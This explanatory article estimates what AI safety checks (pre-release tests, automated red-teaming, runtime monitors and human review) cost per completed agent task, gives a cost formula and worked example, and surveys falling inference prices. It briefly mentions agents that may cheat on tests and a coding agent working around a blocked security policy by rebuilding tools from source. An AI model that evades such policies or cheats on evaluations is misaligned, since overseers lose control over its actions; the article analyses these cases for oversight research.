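# What AI safety checks cost per completed task as inference prices fall

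## What is being paid for when an AI system is checked for safety?

AI safety checks are the tests, monitoring and human review that developers and outside evaluators use to find out whether an AI system can do harm or is already doing it. Much of this checking consists of running AI models, both the model under test and other models that question, monitor or grade it. Running a trained model is called inference, and its price falls every year. But people are also giving AI systems longer tasks, which leave more to check. The cost of checking each completed task depends on both trends, and on the prices of rented machines and skilled people's time. No developer or evaluator appears to publish this cost regularly, so anyone who wants it has to work it out from price lists, test bills and studies of how AI systems use tokens.

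### Tokens and the bill

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and providers charge by the token. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about four characters of English, and 100 tokens at roughly 75 words. The count also depends on the model. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude models from version 4.7 onward produce about 30% more tokens from the same passage than earlier ones, which can partly offset a cut in the price per token.

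Providers charge per million tokens, with separate rates for input, output and cached input. Input tokens are what the customer sends to the model. Output tokens are what the model generates, including reasoning the customer never sees. On Anthropic's and OpenAI's main models, output costs five times as much as input. Cached input is text the provider has recently processed and can reuse, and it is steeply discounted. Anthropic charges $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input on Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model for technical work. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same input and output prices, with cached input at $0.40. Claude Haiku 5.5, at the bottom of Anthropic's range, costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, an eightieth of the Fable prices.

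Anthropic calculates a small bill for a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5, which is priced between those two models at $4 and $20. The first two columns below are Anthropic's figures. The third applies the Haiku 5.5 prices to the same session.

| | Opus 5.5, no caching | Opus 5.5, 40,000 input tokens cached | Haiku 5.5, no caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, 50,000 tokens | $0.20 | $0.048 | $0.005 |
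| Output, 15,000 tokens | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.0075 |
| Machine time, one hour | $0.08 | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Total | $0.58 | $0.428 | $0.0925 |

A weaker model might well need more tokens for the same job, or fail at it. Still, the third column shows how quickly the balance of costs can shift. The tokens there cost little more than a cent, and most of the total is machine rental.

Anthropic also charges half price for requests that can wait. Evaluators can use that discount for single questions and for grading finished runs. A monitor that has to stop an action before it happens cannot use it, and Anthropic does not offer it for the agent sessions it hosts.

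### Agents, and why one task takes hundreds of calls

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats a system as more of an agent the more complex its surroundings are, the less supervision it needs, and the more the model itself decides what happens next.

The model works in a loop. A program sends it the task, the model replies with a command, and the program runs the command and sends back the result, which prompts the next command. The model cannot see what a command did until the program calls it again, so each observation requires at least one call. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which recorded eight models repairing real software faults, describes the feature that matters most for cost, which is that each new call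 carries the whole history of the run so far.

Suppose an agent takes 100 rounds and each round adds 2,000 tokens to the history. The final history is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 10 million tokens in total because it rereads the earlier rounds each time. At the Fable 5.2 input price, that costs around $80 without caching and about $4 with it, half of which is the charge for storing new text in the cache. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. Agentic coding used over 1,000 times as many tokens as chat about code, and in their close study of one model, cached reading was the largest item in the bill even at its discounted rate.

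Runs of this length are ordinary. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 77 command-line tasks with a limit of three hours each. The average task took 262.5 model calls and 27.3 million tokens, and cost an estimated $48.41. Averages for single models ranged from $3.71 to $397.16, with GPT-6 Astra the highest. These estimates assume no cache discount, but OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached input on GPT-6 Astra, so an actual bill could be far smaller. The counts are similar in office work. The reference solutions in *BizAgentBench* (2026), a set of business tasks, average 112 tool calls. A long run is no sign of progress, since one of the models tested there averaged 216 calls and succeeded once in 150 runs.

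An overseer reads an agent's trajectory, which is the full record of a run, including its reasoning, messages, tool calls and results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the agent's own workspace; one renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. An overseer of such a run pays to read all 98 actions to find those two.

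Researchers usually express how capable agents have become as a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defined this as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The researchers' organisation, the nonprofit evaluator METR, pays professionals to do software tasks, times them, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, which was about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

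The time horizon also does not determine how many tokens an agent uses. Bai and colleagues compared experts' estimates of how long each repair would take a developer with the tokens that agents actually used, and the two rankings agreed only modestly (a correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Token use differed by up to thirty times between runs on the same task. When the time horizon doubles, the amount an overseer has to read therefore does not necessarily double or grow by any other fixed multiple. METR also considered time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its older set of tasks, and in November 2026 it added much longer tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

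### Four kinds of check

Capability tests before release measure what a model can do, such as whether it could break into a network or carry out AI research unaided. To test a single model, for example, METR staff connect it to its tools and try it on a small practice set. They then launch six independent runs of every task, about 1,000 in all, each with a token budget (the most tokens the agent may use before the test stops it). Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several reviewers examine those. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

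An evaluator pays for runs of the model under test, runs of helper models, computing environments and people's time, in proportions that vary a good deal. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) breaks down the cost of PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. For each paper, the model under test (OpenAI's o1) cost about $400, a smaller model that graded the result cost $66, and twelve hours on a graphics processor added about $18 at the article's rate. Grading with o1 would have cost about $830 a paper, twice the price of the attempt, so the saving depends on the smaller model grading well enough. In MLE-bench, where agents enter 75 machine-learning competitions, graphics processors account for about half of a $5,500 bill.

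Neither of these is a test for danger, but tests for dangerous capabilities have the same parts and also need to be repeated. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. Running everything eight times to see how consistent the agents are would cost roughly $320,000.

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system behave harmfully, so that its makers can find faults before or during use. People do it by hand, and increasingly models do it too. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes an arrangement in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and a set of tools for the model under test, the target. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try another approach without leaving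 any trace the target can see. A further grading step scores how well the auditor did its job. The cost of this arrangement is mostly tokens, since no real computer has to run the commands, and the auditor can easily use as many tokens as the target. Some auditors also have more to read, such as those in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which can retrieve trajectories from the target's earlier runs, including its reasoning.

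When a system is monitored during use, the customer has already paid for the run, and the safety budget pays for a monitor to check it. The monitor can be a model, a simpler classifier, or a probe that inspects the first model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2's safeguards send many flagged queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, and that the company keeps data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. A researcher with a legitimate question may therefore get a weaker model's answer, a drawback that doesn't appear in the token bill.

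The price of monitoring depends partly on the length and number of trajectories. Anthropic offers Haiku 5.5 for high-volume work such as classification, but charges five times the usual rate once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. Reading a long run in a single prompt therefore incurs the higher rate, but if the run is split up, the monitor may miss a pattern that spans several pieces. The number of trajectories can also grow. Anthropic found in its own testing that Fable 5.2 could direct more than a thousand subagents, each producing work to inspect.

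Paying for human review means paying for reviewers' time. Human review usually comes last, after a cheap check has passed on some share of cases, known as the escalation rate. In PaperBench, for example, a judge model searches the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and marks suspect runs for review (*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, 2026). People also provide the baselines that models are compared with. RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, uses 71 attempts by human experts at tasks of up to eight hours. Evaluators can reuse that baseline for new models, but only while the tasks are still hard enough to be informative.

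### Costs per model and costs per task

Kapoor and colleagues separate the fixed cost of designing an agent from the variable cost of each run, and safety spending divides the same way. A developer pays for capability tests and pre-release red-teaming once per model version, however much people use the model, but pays for monitoring on every task. Human review falls into both groups because people check test results before release and escalated cases afterwards.

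The fixed cost per task falls as a model completes more tasks. A $40,000 round of tests adds $4 to each task if the model completes 10,000 tasks, and four cents if it completes a million. For agents in heavy use, Kapoor and colleagues expect the variable cost to be orders of magnitude larger than the fixed cost. Two things slow the fall in the fixed cost of safety checks. Each new version needs new tests, whose cost is spread over only that version's tasks, and Anthropic has already followed Fable 5 with 5.1 and 5.2. Outside evaluators also pay to repeat many of the tests a developer has already run, because few developers share detailed results.

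A task counts as completed only if it succeeds by some stated criterion, but a monitor has to read the failed runs too, which raises the recurring cost per completed task. In the trials by Li and colleagues, between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went to tasks it never solved. Anyone monitoring those trials would have spent most of the monitoring budget on failed runs.

The future total cost depends on two questions. When the cheapest models cost an eightieth as much as the best, can evaluators afford to make thousands of attempts to break a system instead of a few dozen, and to read every interaction instead of a sample? And as agents take on longer tasks, does the cost of overseeing each task rise faster than inference prices fall?

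## How can safety cost be expressed per completed task?

The closest existing measure is cost-of-pass, which *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines as the expected cost of getting one correct answer from a model. It equals the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that the attempt succeeds. An agent that costs $4 a run and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of $8, because it needs two runs on average for each success. A model that never succeeds has an infinite cost-of-pass, whatever its token price.

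Erol and colleagues counted only token costs in their main tests, but they explain how to add others, such as automatic or human checks on each attempt and a share of fixed costs. In their hypothetical customer support centre, an expert reads each conversation and repairs the model's mistakes, so the cost of a resolved query includes the expert's wages. The same arithmetic can give a safety cost per completed task by including the cost of the checks and leaving out the cost of running the agent.

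In a July 2026 note on capability metrics, METR treats an agent's score as a function of how much someone spends on it. Evaluators usually fix the spending and compare scores, but they can also fix the score and compare the spending needed to reach it. Cost-of-pass is close to the second approach, with one success as the target. For safety checks, the equivalent of a score is the share of harmful behaviour they catch, so checking has become cheaper only if it costs less to catch the same share. METR adds that spending should ideally include all costs, such as the cost of running an experiment, and not just inference.

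### Why failed attempts count

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compares ways of connecting agents to their tools on one software task, gives costs only for runs that finished the job and reports the completion rate separately. It argues that a failed run delivers nothing, so its cost per unit of work is unbounded, and that an average of failed and successful runs doesn't accurately describe either kind.

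That rule is reasonable for estimating what a finished job costs to run, but it suits safety spending badly, because an overseer has to check every run without knowing which will fail. A run that fails at its task can also do harm, such as deleting someone's files. Failed runs also tend to be longer. In the same comparison, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, against 81,510 for the median completed run. *CURA* (2026), a study of an alarm for agents that operate a computer through its screen, found an average cost of $0.312 for failed tasks and $0.085 for solved ones.

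If half of all runs fail and failed transcripts are twice as long as successful ones, counting only successful runs would leave out two thirds of the monitoring cost.

Dividing by the average success rate works when every task is equally hard or the agent gets only one try at each. When tasks vary in difficulty and the agent retries, it underestimates the attempts needed per completion. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives a simple example in which half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance. One attempt at each task completes half of them, so each completion takes two attempts on average. But nine in ten of the remaining tasks are hard, so a second attempt at every unfinished task raises completion only to 59%, and the average rises to about 2.5 attempts per completion. If every task had a 50% chance instead, the second attempt would raise completion to 75% and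 the average would stay at two.

An agent that retried every task until it succeeded would need even more attempts per completed task. The easy tasks would take 1.1 attempts on average and the hard ones ten, for an overall average of about 5.6. Dividing one by the first round's 50% success rate would give an estimate of only two.

Huang then replayed recorded runs of one coding agent on 500 software repair tasks. Allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised completion from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per completion from $0.70 to $1.32. Each extra completion cost about $3 on the second attempt, $7 on the third and $10 on the fourth. These are the agent's own costs. The cost of a monitor that reads every attempt would rise in much the same way, because more and more of it would go to tasks that are unlikely to succeed.

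### The formula

If testing one version of a model before release costs F, and people complete N tasks with that version, the testing cost per completed task is F/N.

The recurring cost starts with M, the average cost of monitoring one attempt, successful or not. A person reviews some share q of the attempts, and each review costs H, so overseeing an average attempt costs M + qH. Finally, r is the success rate, meaning completed tasks divided by all attempts, retries included. Each completed task takes 1/r attempts, and the overseer pays for every one of them. The safety cost per completed task, S, is therefore:

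S = F/N + (M + qH)/r

The part in brackets resembles a formula in *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) for the expected cost of a case that an agent handles with occasional human help. Each decision the agent makes alone has a low cost, and each decision it passes to a person has a higher one. The expected cost is the number of decisions times the low cost, plus the number of escalations times the difference between the two costs. The formula adds only the difference because the person decides in the agent's place. In S, the monitor has already read the transcript by the time a reviewer opens it, so all of H is added.

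M includes more than token costs. The alarm in *CURA* makes no language model calls. At each step, it runs a small fixed network over a screenshot and updates six signals, so it has no token cost, but it still needs a machine to run on.

### A worked example

These figures are illustrative. A developer spends $2 million on tests before release, and users go on to complete 10 million tasks. Each attempt leaves a transcript of 200,000 tokens, as in the earlier example of a 100-round run. A monitor reads each transcript once, at $0.20 per million tokens, so M is $0.04. A person reviews one attempt in a thousand, at $10 per review. Half of all attempts succeed.

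| | Calculation | Cost per completed task | After a tenfold fall in token prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release (F/N) | $2 million ÷ 10 million | $0.20 | $0.11 |
| Monitoring (M/r) | $0.04 ÷ 0.5 | $0.08 | $0.008 |
| Human review (qH/r) | 0.001 × $10 ÷ 0.5 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Total (S) | | $0.30 | $0.138 |

The last column assumes that half of the testing bill pays for people's time, which does not get cheaper when tokens do. A tenfold fall in token prices then cuts S by a factor of only 2.2. If tokens were free, S would still be $0.12, all of it labour.

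Of these inputs, only the token price comes from a real bill. *SecProbe* (2026) gives it as the input price of GPT-5.6-Luna, a cheap OpenAI model that the paper used to generate security tests for coding agents. The $2 million testing bill is the least certain guess, because it covers a whole programme of tests and the staff to run it, while published figures usually cover one test at a time. *SecProbe*, for example, budgeted about $5,000 to run nine models on 353 tasks with two agent programs.

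The monitoring cost depends heavily on how often the monitor rereads the transcript. Its written verdict adds little, since 1,000 tokens at Luna's output price of $1.20 per million cost about a tenth of a cent. But a monitor that has to stop harmful actions as they happen must read the transcript while the agent is still working. If it rereads the history at every round, as the agent does, it processes about 10 million tokens per attempt. Even at the cached price of $0.02 per million, this brings M to about $0.24 and raises S from $0.30 to $0.70.

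A developer can also spend more in advance to save later. Kapoor and colleagues found that tuning an agent for a question-answering test saved enough to cover its one-off cost after 1,350 tasks. Likewise, if $100,000 of extra development work on a monitor halved M in the example, each completed task would cost four cents less, and the developer would recover the money after 2.5 million tasks.

### How the figure can mislead

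S can fall even if checking gets no cheaper, and the most worrying reason is that the developer checks less. If the monitor in the example reads only one transcript in ten, monitoring costs $0.008 per completed task, the same as after a tenfold price cut. Halving the tests before release saves another ten cents. Someone who sees only the total could easily mistake these cuts for progress.

Erol and colleagues found a similar weakness in cost-of-pass. They had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, guess at random on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its cost was about $0.0002 per question, compared with $8.07 for the best genuine model. The guesser scores better because it is right about a quarter of the time and costs almost nothing to run. A monitor that approves everything would score best on S in the same way. The remedies Erol and colleagues suggest include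 excluding useless systems from the comparison and setting a stricter standard of success. For safety checks, that would mean comparing costs only among monitors that reach a stated catch rate.

Changes in N can affect S more than anything else does. With the same tests, monitoring and prices, S is $2.10 if people complete 1 million tasks and $0.12 if they complete 100 million. A developer will therefore report a far higher S a month after release than a year after. N also depends on what someone counts as a task. Splitting each job into ten smaller ones multiplies N by ten without changing the work or the checks.

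Easier tasks lower S too. Suppose the 20 million attempts in the example succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. N rises to 16 million, each completed task needs fewer attempts, and S drops to about $0.19. A better model attempting the same tasks would produce the same drop, so comparing values of S only makes sense if the mix of tasks stays the same.

Safety cost per completed task also depends on what counts as success. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use a computer, counts a run as successful only if the agent completes the task and passes a set of safety checks. One of its tasks is to delete a user's YouTube history. An agent that also deletes unrelated history fails, even though it did what the user asked. If one in ten of the successes in the example broke a safety rule, this standard would lower r to 0.45 and N to 9 million, and raise S to $0.33. The stricter standard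 seems better, because counting unsafe completions as successes makes safety look cheaper. It is harder to apply outside a benchmark, though. *OSGuard* can check file contents and permissions because its designers knew in advance what the agent should leave alone.

Even with a strict definition of success, S counts what a developer spends on checks but not the harm that gets past them. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) includes such losses by putting a dollar price on each error. It estimates about $333 for a mistaken medical diagnosis, based on the average malpractice payout and the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. Even rare errors can cost more than the checks. If one completed task in 10,000 caused $5,000 of undetected damage, the average loss would be $0.50 per task, more than the whole of S in the example. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that for meaningful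 work people should usually pay for the most powerful model available, because errors are likely to cost far more than inference. The same reasoning favours paying for a better monitor, at least where someone can estimate the damage. Medical diagnosis has a long record of lawsuits on which to base an estimate, but there is nothing comparable yet for agents that misuse a company's systems.

Restrictions on the agent add another cost that is mostly hidden. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested a coding agent under a strict security policy based on US government standards. On two selected tasks, with 100 runs under each condition, the median cost of a run roughly tripled. The agent still succeeded 84% of the time on one task, but its success rate on the other fell from 90% to 29%. Almost all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as rebuilding tools from source code after the policy had blocked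 the normal way of getting them. The lower success rate would raise S, but S would not include the agent's tripled bill.

### What to report beside it

S means little unless the developer also publishes what the checks detect. The most useful figures to include are the share of harmful actions the monitor catches when evaluators plant them in a test, and how often it raises a false alarm. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines two more rates that would help. The violation rate measures how often agents take unsafe actions, leak data or produce forbidden content, and the intervention rate measures how often a supervisor has to step in. The intervention rate differs from q, since a reviewer might read a thousand transcripts and step in twice.

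METR points out that improving reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than improving it from 40% to 45%, and suggests counting how many times the error rate has fallen by a factor of ten. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions misses a tenth as many as one that catches 90%. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that two systems with the same expected cost on their measure can carry very different risks, for example if one monitor misses several small errors and another misses a single disaster.

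It also helps to compare S with the agent's own cost. In the example, an agent running on Claude Fable 5.2 with caching would spend about $4 on input per attempt, or $8 per completed task, so the $0.30 of safety spending would add about 4%. On GPT-5.6-Luna, input would cost about $0.24 per attempt, or $0.48 per completed task, and the same $0.30 would add over 60%, which could decide whether the service is worth offering. These figures leave out output tokens and generously assume that the cheaper model succeeds just as often.

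*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows that the cost of checks is fairly easy to measure as a share of the agent's cost, although its checks were for correctness, not safety. Having four critic models review the agent's work once cost about $0.14 per trial, against $0.48 for the agent. Four rounds of review also cost about $0.14, but the agent revised its work between rounds, which raised its own cost to $0.63. The checks therefore fell from 29% of the agent's cost to 22%, even though they cost the same and the total rose. Because a share can mislead too, it should be reported with the dollar amounts.

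Developers should also report token counts. Kapoor and colleagues note that buyers need dollar costs, but that these make poor scientific measurements because prices change. If a developer reports how many tokens its monitors read and the price it paid for them, anyone can recalculate S at next year's prices and see how much of any fall in S came from cheaper tokens.

### What developers disclose

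Developers do not appear to disclose enough for an outsider to calculate S. OpenAI has come closest, putting the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20% (Constantin, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026). In the worked example, monitoring adds 1% to the cost of an agent running on Fable 5.2 and about 17% to the cost of one running on Luna. If OpenAI's percentage is relative to the compute being monitored, it suggests monitoring much more thorough than a single reading by a cheap model, at least for expensive agents. Converting it into S would still require the average cost of an attempt, the success rate, and the costs of testing and human review.

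Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026. EconoTimes repeated the figure in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Because the figure covers one week at one company and is a share of research compute rather than a cost per task, it cannot be used to work out what Anthropic spends to monitor a customer's agent.

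Company accounts are less helpful. The research group Epoch AI has divided spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety. It also notes that companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI (2026), reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in disclosure about computing resources and what happens after release.

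*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work in hours of processor time, with monitoring as one of the categories. The log is meant to let outsiders verify a slowdown in AI development, but it would also show how much computing power goes into monitoring. To calculate a cost per completed task, a developer would still have to count attempts and successes. That is simple on a benchmark but much harder in ordinary use, where often nobody records whether the agent did the job.

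## How fast are inference prices falling, and for which models?

Recalculating S at next year's prices requires a forecast of those prices, and published estimates differ widely. One index falls by 7% a year. One study finds that prices fall to one-thirteenth of their level each year, while another finds that the cost of running the best models at least triples each year. All three can be true because each holds something different constant.

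The change in what a customer pays depends on which model they use. Suppose a company sells one model at $10 per million tokens. A year later, it still charges $10 for that model, but it also sells a small model that does equally good work for $1 and a better model that costs $10 and writes five times as many tokens on each task. A customer who stays with the old model pays the same as before. One who switches to the small model gets the same quality for a tenth of the price, and one who switches to the better model pays five times as much per task.

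The small model determines the fixed-capability price, the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance with any model. The better model determines the frontier price, the cost of running the most capable models available at the time.

### The cheapest way to reach a given score

The best-known estimate of the fixed-capability price comes from Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). Roodman calculated the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks at different dates since 2023. The benchmarks cover science (the multiple-choice exam GPQA Diamond), mathematics, and games of skill such as chess. The price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. It fell faster for maths problems, by a factor of 16 to 19 a year, and more slowly for game puzzles, by a factor of 7 to 10.

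*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) illustrates the trend with GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, OpenAI released a model in its o3 series that could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. This case is extreme, since the average rate would give about a 47-fold drop over 18 months. Shorter answers probably account for much of the difference in price per question. At Luna's output price of $1.20 per million tokens, $0.0004 buys at most 330 tokens, while 30 cents would buy 7,500 tokens even at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million.

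The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the decline has slowed to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up. Running costs should therefore fall faster for a monitor built on a brand-new model than for one that already runs on an old, cheap model.

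Some estimates are much higher than 13 times a year. Epoch AI's earlier figures, from 2025, ranged from 9 to 900 times a year depending on the score, and the steepest falls were all recent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives about 73 times a year on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On the same index, the cost of one level of performance fell from $1.22 per task in February 2026 to $0.022 in August, according to CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*. That is a 56-fold drop in under six months, and extrapolating from it would be rash.

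Cost declines can also stall. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's costs for FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. An evaluator who had budgeted for a steady thirteenfold fall on that benchmark would have run out of money before the drop.

Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. One reader of their article commented that finished work also requires retries, a verifier and human sign-off, and expected the total price to fall much more slowly, as it does in the previous section's worked example.

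### The bill for a whole benchmark

A lower estimate, of 5 to 10 times a year, comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, which gives the bill for running the whole test. Then they fitted this equation:

log(bill) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

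The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the log of the cost at a constant score. The logit transformation stretches score differences near 0% and 100%, where an extra percentage point is harder to gain. In their main analysis, the researchers dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, reasoning that a sensible buyer would ignore it.

| Benchmark | Yearly price reduction, best-value models (90% interval) | Yearly price reduction, all models (90% interval) |
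|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8× (2.1 to 6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (maths) | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0× (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7× (0.7 to 32.2) | 1.6× (0.4 to 6.9) |

A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the evidence for a fall is weakest for software repair, the closest of the three to the work agents do. That result comes from only 13 data points, and Gundlach and colleagues say it is consistent with no progress. The evidence for a rapid fall is strong only for exam questions.

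Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's figures from 2025. Their data start later, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. They include many more models. They also count whole bills, whereas the earlier work counted prices per token, which misses the extra tokens that reasoning models use. The gap between token prices and whole bills can be large. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task. In 21.8% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, up to 28 times as much.

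Gundlach and colleagues also found, as Epoch AI had in 2025, that high performance gets cheaper faster than low performance. The cost fell by a factor of 31 per year for models in the top band of GPQA Diamond scores, but by a factor of only 1.7 for those in the bottom band.

In the same study, the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period, because the record holders were larger and reasoned for longer. Gundlach and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which inference becomes ten times cheaper but scoring one more percentage point takes a hundred times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The range is rough, since only five to seven models per benchmark ever held the record. But the increase matters for safety testing, because the newest model is usually the one that evaluators most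 need to test.

Higher spending also explains some of the apparent progress in models' abilities. Roughly half of the improvement in GPQA Diamond scores was associated with higher spending, but the link was much weaker in maths and software repair.

### An index for the whole market

Both of these fixed-capability estimates track the lowest prices available. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead builds a price index for the whole market, much as economists do for computers. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores, and measures the trend from January 2025 to July 2026 in two ways.

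The simpler way is a matched-model index, which follows each model's own price from month to month. It fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or 7%. Zhu's main index is hedonic, meaning that it adjusts for quality by fitting this equation:

log(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect

The month effects track the price of a given capability over time. This price index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

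Zhu splits that figure into two parts. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, by 0.07 a year in logs, while the market value of their added capability came to 0.58 a year. Subtracting the second from the first gives the fall of 0.51. Developers seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead released better ones at similar prices. Half of the cumulative fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when the new models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

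The size of the fall also depends on how Zhu measures capability. Six of the nine benchmarks he could test behave differently for newer models, possibly because those models saw the questions in training. Leaving out those six hardly changes the ranking of models, but it changes the estimated distances between them, which the index depends on. Across all his treatments, prices fall by 29% to 59% a year.

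A 40% fall is still much smaller than a thirteenfold one. Averaging over the whole market explains little of the gap. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a given capability, the price fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the threshold. A likelier reason is that Zhu measures the price of a token, while Roodman measures the price of an answer. If a newer model reaches the same score with a tenth of the tokens, Roodman's measure includes that saving, but Zhu's doesn't. Newer models can also use more tokens, as they did in the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, and the price of an answer then falls less than the price of a token. The studies also cover different periods.

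The measured fall in prices may also depend on which models people buy. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a simpler version of Zhu's index fell by 86% over the year, and by 95%, or about twentyfold, when he gave more weight to the models people used most. These figures cover only models sold through a single marketplace.

The most useful index for costing safety checks would track the price per completed task. Zhu tried to build one by multiplying each model's posted price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The log of the index rises by 0.31 a year in one version, rises by 0.79 in another and falls by 0.48 in a third. All three intervals include zero, so the data do not establish whether the price per task is rising or falling.

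The main problem is the token counts, which Artificial Analysis measured only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month, so two thirds of his observations use token counts measured later, and the series cannot show changes in the number of tokens a model uses. The counts also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so they cannot confirm or refute the thirteenfold fall. In November 2026, Zhu withdrew the per-task result in the first version of his paper because the data did not support it. In the same revision he lowered his main estimate from 0.73 to 0.51, after finding that an apparent plunge in August came from a change of data source. He concludes that a per-task index needs token counts measured every month.

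The table shows what a dollar's worth of use would cost a year later at each of these rates.

| Estimate | What stays the same | Cost a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | The model | $0.93 |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | Capability, across the market | $0.60 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fixed performance | Benchmark score, best-value models | $0.10 to $0.20 |
| Roodman | Benchmark score, cheapest model | $0.08 |
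| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier | Use of the record-holding model | $3 to $18 |

### What customers paid in 2026

Posted prices leave out discounts and don't reflect which models people choose. *The AI boom has a new complication*, an Axios article by Phillips (2026), reports two indices of what customers paid, both of which fell steeply in 2026. The data company Silicon Data put the average price at $2.07 per million tokens in late May and at less than $1 in October. An index from Ramp, which manages company spending, tracks what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. It peaked at $1.22 in late February and had fallen 48% by October. Measuring from the peak exaggerates Ramp's trend, but both drops are large for a few months.

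Both figures average across all kinds of token, so they can fall even if no list price changes. For the 100-round agent run described earlier, input on Fable 5.2 averages $8 per million tokens without caching and about 40 cents with it. As customers move from short chats to long agent runs, cached text makes up more of what they buy and the average price drops, although each task may cost far more than a chat did. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, told Phillips that this shift was one cause of the decline.

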